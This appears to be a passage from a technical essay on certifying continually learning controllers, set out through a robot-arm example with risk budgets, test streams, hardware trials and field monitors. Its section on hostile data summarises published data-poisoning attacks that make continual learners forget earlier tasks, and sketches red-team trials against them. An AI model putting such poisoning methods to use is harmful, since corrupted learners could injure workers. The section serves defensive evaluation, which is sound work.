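For now, a ban on continual learners in passenger aircraft is easy to defend. A controller that changes every few days can't build up a long enough safety record, and an aircraft in flight has few safe states to fall back on.

A ban also keeps responsibility clear. The FAA holds the designer and developer, not the software, responsible for a system's performance. If an airline's flights trained the controller, the manufacturer would be responsible for parameters it had never seen, learned from data it had not chosen. Contracts could divide the liability, but somebody would still need the authority and knowledge to stop a bad update.

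Pilots too need to know what the aircraft will do, and the FAA stresses that they must understand an automated system's modes and malfunctions. Training can prepare them for a frozen controller's known weaknesses, but a controller that keeps learning could lose one weakness and develop another between two flights. On NASA's F-15, the pilots and the neural network had to adapt to each other.

The main argument against a ban is that it can keep outdated models in service while motors wear and products change. Regulators closely examine the risk of an update during approval, but the harm from not updating is much harder to see. EASA allows manufacturers to retrain a model offline, so aircraft software can still be updated under its ban, with a delay that depends on how long each approval takes.

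A calculation with invented figures shows how the two risks compare. Suppose 1,000 arms run continuously, and wear raises each arm's dangerous failure rate by 10⁻⁸ per hour every month. A new release fully corrects for the wear, but hidden faults in each release cause an average of 0.01 dangerous failures across the fleet. With N evenly spaced releases a year, the expected number of extra failures per year is

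0.01N + 0.53/N

The first term is the harm from bad releases. The second is the harm from outdated ones, which falls as releases become more frequent.

| Releases per year | From bad releases | From outdated models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 88 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

One release a year is over three times as harmful as seven, so slow approval is harmful too, but updating every 100 hours is worse. If better testing cut the harm from each release to a hundredth, the best number would rise from about seven a year to about 72, close to the arm's own schedule. In this example, how often the arm should update depends on how well engineers can test it, and faster learning alone would not justify more frequent updates.

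The calculation assumes gradual wear. A ban on learning is harder to justify when an aircraft is suddenly damaged in flight, because no approval process can finish before it lands. If the ordinary controller and its fallback have both lost control, even an unreliable learner could improve the chance of survival. The case for such an exception is still weak, because NASA's tests with a frozen tail surface showed little or no benefit. But a rule that forbids all learning would exclude the exception even if strong evidence for it emerged.

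A blanket ban on continual learning would be much harder to justify for a robot arm that can stop, because the arm can learn behind an update gate while its stop function stays fixed. European machinery law already permits this arrangement and leaves manufacturers and notified bodies to decide which tests are good enough.

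## An evaluation procedure that could support certification

A certificate for a frozen controller covers one set of parameters. The robot arm replaces its parameters about 88 times a year, so a useful certificate would have to cover the whole learning process, including the training program, the data it accepts, the stored examples, the update gate and the rules for rollback.

*SoK* (2026) studies product evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer security, and describes the same difficulty with software that changes every day or week. By the time a months-long evaluation ends, the certified version is out of date. Evaluators could instead certify the process that produces the versions and spot-check some of them, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Neither approach has a workable scheme yet, but certification of the arm could combine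 them, because the arm's stop function is already a stable core.

The following procedure has seven steps. It combines published practice with proposals, and nobody has tried the full sequence on a real machine.

| Step | Published practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the hazard and its risk budget | Ordinary safety engineering | None |
| 2. Turn the budget into a limit on drops | Risk limits for reactor equipment outages | One limit for depth, length and frequency |
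| 3. Declare what may change | Change plans for medical devices | Speed of learning and sources of data |
| 4. Build test streams | Graded changes in image experiments | Recurring, faulty and hostile changes |
| 5. Run the learning process many times | Tests after every update in image experiments | Tests of danger, with enough runs for a stated confidence |
| 6. Repeat on hardware | Integration testing | Comparison of real and simulated drops |
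| 7. Set field limits and triggers | Monitoring, logging and rollback | Triggers based on the budget's assumptions |

### A budget for drops

The hazard is that the arm crushes a worker's hand. Suppose the risk assessment allows 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or 0.88 a year across 1,000 arms running continuously. Half of this budget covers drops in performance after updates, and the other half covers the rest of the arm's working time. The even split is arbitrary, and engineers could give more to whichever part is harder to control.

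The limit on drops is then

f × q × λ_d × d ≤ 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Here f is the number of updates per hour, q the share of updates after which a drop reaches the motors, λ_d the dangerous failure rate during a drop, and d the mean length of a drop in hours. With one update per 100 hours, f is 0.01, so each update may add 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected failures.

Engineers who don't know how deep a drop will be can assume the worst case, in which the arm makes a dangerous movement every time a worker reaches in and only the stop function protects the worker. If workers reach in ten times an hour and the stop function fails once in 10,000 attempts, λ_d is 10⁻³ per hour. Without a gate, any update could cause a drop, so the permitted length of a drop is 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 10⁻³ = 0.005 hours, or 18 seconds. If a gate lets a drop through after at most 1% of updates, the permitted length is 30 minutes.

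These limits depend on how often the stop function fails. If a badly performing network moved the arm so awkwardly that the function failed ten times as often, both limits would shrink to a tenth. The limits also apply to the mean length of the drops, so the earlier learner with mostly one-second drops and a few ten-minute ones would exceed the 18-second limit.

With a gate, the 30 minutes is in practice a deadline for rolling back a bad version. Once a version passes the gate, its parameters stay fixed for 100 hours, so it can't recover by itself. A bad version that ran until the next update would use 200 times its share of the budget. A monitor that counts mishandled items could raise an alarm within minutes, but only while the affected product is on the conveyor. If an update damages the arm's grip on cartons while it is packing iron fittings, the fault stays hidden until cartons return,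 and the 30 minutes start then.

The budget doesn't limit the peak rate, which is still 10⁻³ per hour during a drop, so engineers should also set a ceiling on that rate. One way to stay below it is to run each new version at reduced speed until it has handled every current product.

The other half of the budget sets the gate's pass mark. Between drops, the stop function still fails once in 10,000 attempts, so the arm may make one dangerous movement per 2,000 hours, or one in 20,000 reaches.

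### Declaring what may change

Jang and colleagues base their gate for industrial controllers on a written "deployment contract" that specifies the conditions the controller must handle, the highest acceptable chance of failure, the permitted error in the decision and the fallback controller. In their experiments, 70% of the conditions were ordinary and 30% were stressful.

Such a contract is enough for a finished controller. A learner's contract also has to limit how the controller may change. For the arm, it might contain these terms:

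- **What changes:** the last two layers of the packing network, but never the stop function or the gate
- **How fast:** one update per 100 working hours, with at most 4,000 gradient steps and a named optimiser
- **From which data:** the arm's own sensor records and a protected store of old examples
- **Where:** rigid items of up to ten kilograms, where workers reach in at most ten times an hour
- **Fallback:** the last approved version, or standstill if that also fails

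Changing any of these terms creates a different learning process, which needs new trials. This includes the optimiser, which strongly affected how deep the drops were on the split digits.

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple check for such lists. Every requirement should refer to at least one operating condition, and every condition should appear in at least one requirement. If the arm's contract limited the weight of items but no safety requirement depended on weight, the list would be incomplete.

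### Streams that change in awkward ways

A test stream is a sequence of recorded or simulated work that the learner trains on during a trial. The rotated digits of De Lange and colleagues are a good template because they vary only the size of the change. Testing the arm requires several kinds of stream.

| Change | Example for the arm | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | Cartons that become 10%, 50%, 100% or 400% heavier in separate runs | The size of change at which drops exceed their limit |
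| Abrupt | Cartons one day and iron fittings the next, or a motor that loses a fifth of its torque | Deep drops, or adaptation that is too slow |
| Recurring | Cartons that return after 1, 10 or 50 updates | Forgetting, and errors that repetitive work had hidden |
| Faulty | A force sensor that reads 10% low, missing records, or an update that stops halfway | Learning from bad data, or a rollback that fails |

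Some streams should combine these changes. Performance may drop most when a new product, a worn motor and a jam coincide, so the simulated workers should reach in more often at those times.

Random streams will probably miss such combinations. Agogino and colleagues warn that random testing may be insufficient for a well-trained component. They describe adaptive stress testing, in which a second learning program alters the inputs to a simulation until the component fails. The method assumes that the component is deterministic, so engineers would have to fix the arm's random seeds during the search. They would also have to extend the search from single episodes of work to whole training streams, which would take far more computation.

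### Hostile data

De Lange and colleagues warn that someone who controls the data stream could deliberately cause drops in performance. Studies of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, support this concern. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) altered the training data for a new task, which reduced performance on one chosen earlier task. They attacked the parameter-penalty methods EWC and SI on variants of the MNIST digits. These learners have limited access to old data, which makes it hard to check whether performance on an earlier task has fallen.

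*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) caused severe forgetting in several methods of the same general type. The attacker needed the model's current parameters and the data for the newest task, but nothing from earlier tasks, so keeping the earlier data secret would not have prevented the attack.

*PACOL* (2023) reports that wrong labels did significantly more damage in continual learning than in offline training. The learner could forget the target task while its performance on other tasks seemed unaffected. Another attack, which left the labels correct, was harder for data filters to detect.

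The arm's gate should have a separate pass mark for each product, because an average over all products could hide an attack that affects only cartons. It should also use test data that cannot be altered through the learner's data stream. Otherwise an attacker could corrupt the training and test data together.

To build a hostile stream, engineers first state what an attacker could access. Somebody on the factory floor might put odd items on the conveyor, and somebody with network access might alter stored records. An independent team then gets the same access in a simulation, within a stated limit such as 1% of the records, and tries to cause the most dangerous drop in performance. The three studies tried to cause lasting forgetting, but this team should also look for brief drops, because a saboteur may need only a few minutes.

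Attack trials should be left out of the estimate that drops get through after at most 1% of updates. An attacker can repeat whatever works, so the frequency of success in random trials is a poor measure of the risk. A better rule is that no attack within the stated limits may push the dangerous failure rate above the ceiling. Testing can't rule out a cleverer attack, which is a good reason to restrict access to the data as well.

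### Running the learning process

Each trial starts with the approved controller, a new random seed and a new data stream, and continues through one or more updates. Engineers test every version that could control the motors. The arm trains a separate copy, so only the versions that pass the gate need testing. If the arm updated the controller while using it, the intermediate versions would need testing too.

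Showing with 95% confidence that drops get through after at most 1% of updates takes about 300 trial updates in which no drop gets through. These would take 3.4 years on one machine at the arm's normal pace, so most have to run in simulation. The true rate also needs to be well below 1% for the arm to have a good chance of passing. The arm would pass only 22% of the time if the rate were 0.5%, and 74% of the time if it were 0.1%.

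The 300 updates must be independent. Successive updates in one run share parameters and stored examples, so one bad update may cause another. The safest approach is to use 300 separate runs and choose one update from each at random before seeing the results. Each of the four kinds of change also needs its own 300 runs, for a total of 1,200, because good results on graded changes could otherwise hide bad ones on abrupt changes.

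Engineers can test one version against the pass mark of one dangerous movement in 20,000 reaches by simulating 60,000 reaches with the stop function switched off. If none leads to a dangerous movement, the version meets the mark with 95% confidence. At two seconds per reach, testing 1,200 versions takes 40,000 hours of simulated time, or 40 hours on 1,000 simulators running at normal speed. If the arm learned live and took 4,000 gradient steps per update, testing every intermediate version would take 18 years on the same simulators. Keeping the learner away from the motors therefore makes the arm much faster to evaluate as well as safer.

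De Lange and colleagues also suggest merging test data from similar tasks into groups of fixed size, so the number of tests would grow more slowly as the arm learned new products. But merging the data for two kinds of carton could hide a failure on one of them, so the gate should still test each kind separately.

People other than the developers should help design the tests. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. Its final tests must be independent of development, and their data deliberately include a high proportion of difficult cases.

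In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and applied it to a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones.

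A separate team, whose plan the developers could not see during development, got similar results from 500 random trials. It then ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started near an obstacle. The vehicle succeeded in 57.6% of these, and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. The lower success rate could easily be due to chance, but the vehicle had clearly exceeded its limit on unsafe time, and Imrie and colleagues advised revising the training and test plans.

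Even the random trials did not show that the vehicle met this limit, because the requirement applied to each mission and both teams compared it with an average. A mean of 15.9 steps could include many missions of more than 20. The arm's evaluators should instead count the versions that break a limit, however well the others perform.

### Checking the simulator on real arms

A simulator that is accurate for a robot arm's ordinary work can still be wrong about when the arm drops objects. This is because a badly performing arm moves in unusual ways, and engineers may have few records of such movements to check the simulator against.

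Jang and colleagues checked their simulated paper mill against production records they had set aside. They compared the distribution of each measurement, the way measurements depended on earlier ones, and the response to a sudden change in a command. These three comparisons are a sensible minimum for the arm's simulator, which must also reproduce the effects of learning.

Engineers could therefore run 30 updates on real arms behind a fence, with force sensors in place of workers' hands, and give the simulator the same data. They would also run some versions that the gate had rejected, to see real drops. If real drops were twice as long as simulated ones, engineers should at least double the simulated lengths before comparing them with the limit. With ten arms, the 30 updates would take about two weeks.

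Thirty hardware updates with no drop getting through would show only that drops get through after fewer than about 10% of updates. The 1% figure would still come from simulation, so the hardware trials mainly test whether the simulator can be trusted. This remains the weakest part of the procedure. Imrie and colleagues leave trials on a physical robot to future work, and Jang and colleagues tested their gate only in simulation.

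The trials should also use the computer that will control the arm in service. Paterson and colleagues note, for example, that compressing a network to fit a small on-board computer can reduce its performance. Engineers following AMLAS therefore repeat the deployment checks whenever a component changes.

### Limits and triggers in the field

Field monitoring has to show whether the assumptions behind the evaluation remain true. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and Paterson, 2023) proposes searching the safety case for assumptions that could become false and building a monitor for each. When a monitor triggers, people assess the effect on the safety case and may restrict the machine's use instead of retraining it. The paper covers only offline retraining, but the same monitors would suit the arm.

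The arm's budget assumes ten reaches an hour. If workers start reaching in 30 times an hour, λ_d triples and the 30-minute limit falls to ten minutes. A simple counter could detect this and slow the arm until somebody reassesses the risk. The 1% assumption is also easy to check across a fleet. A thousand arms that learn separately make about 1,680 updates a week, so at most about 17 drops should get through. A week with 40 drops would be strong evidence that the assumption had failed. The fleet should then stop learning and keep its last approved versions.

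Other triggers could include a rollback that takes longer than 30 minutes, a sudden rise in the number of versions the gate rejects, or more frequent use of the stop function. Engineers also need enough information to repeat an update, including the data, random seed, old parameters and gate results. Imrie and colleagues recommend logging sequences of behaviour rather than single faulty outputs, because an action may be dangerous only in combination with earlier ones.

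Researchers have begun to connect such monitoring to certification. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work in which changed conditions trigger the collection of new evidence and a new safety evaluation. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, UL 4600 counts a safety argument as valid only if valid evidence supports every claim. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* accordingly recommends recording the assumptions under which each piece of evidence remains valid and calls for research into rules for updating that evidence.

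### What existing methods leave out

The list by Agogino and colleagues includes evidence about the operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. All of this would be useful for the arm, but the list focuses on networks that train offline on labelled examples and then stay fixed. It also doesn't cover how much evidence is enough for a given level of danger, so it has no equivalent of the 300 updates.

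Engineers estimate performance in use from test data that have the same statistical distribution as the training data. This method doesn't transfer well to continual learners, which train on one distribution after another. A continual learner's old skills may get worse when its latest training data contain few examples of them, and test data with the same distribution could miss the decline. The test data therefore have to represent all the work the machine may still have to do, whatever it has been learning recently.

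AMLAS covers more of the process, from safety requirements to deployment. Researchers have applied it to a wildfire detector, automatic braking for pedestrians, and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. But it focuses on offline supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues leave assurance throughout a system's life to future work. The version by Imrie and colleagues covers reinforcement learning, but it evaluates a trained controller rather than one that keeps learning in service.

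*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a reusable argument for systems that change and return to service. The paper mainly addresses generative and other advanced AI, so engineers would have to add physical factors, such as stopping distances and worker exposure.

Robot-learning benchmarks such as Continual World and LIBERO test learners on series of simulated manipulation tasks, which are closer to the arm's work than classifying photographs. Their main scores measure success, transfer between tasks and forgetting, but they don't simulate a worker reaching in or limit dangerous movements during an update. The CartPole and InvertedPendulum experiments measured temporary drops in performance much more closely, but balancing a pole provides little information about the risk of crushing someone's hand. A useful benchmark for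 the arm would combine frequent tests with realistic contact, people within reach and faulty data.

### Unforeseen changes and cost

No test stream can include a change that nobody thought of. The arm can respond to some of these changes by stopping when an item or sensor reading falls outside its contract and excluding the new data from training. This works for an item that weighs 12 kilograms, but it may not work for a carton of normal weight whose liquid contents shift during a lift.

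The drop budget gives some protection even then, because it is set as if every reach meets a dangerous movement, whatever causes the movement. That protection fails if the same change also weakens the stop function, as oil on the brakes would. Testing the brakes at the start of every shift may therefore improve safety more than adding a hundred more imagined changes to the test streams.

People also have to check whether the list of hazards is still complete. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose clinical use revealed a hazard its designers had missed. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and a monitor that checked only the diagnosis would have recorded this as a success.

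Cost is a serious objection, more because of engineering time than computing. Engineers have to build and check the simulator, run the hardware trials and investigate every trigger. But they would not repeat all of this after each of the 88 updates a year, because the trials cover the learning process that produces those updates. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, treats every intervention as a new claim that needs its own evidence, but does not require rerunning every test. For a new gripper, the arm's makers might repeat the handling and hardware trials but keep the evidence about data storage and rollback.

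For many factories, even this procedure will cost more than learning in service is worth. They would do better with a robot arm that doesn't learn in service and gets a few well-tested releases a year, unless conditions change faster than engineers can prepare new releases.
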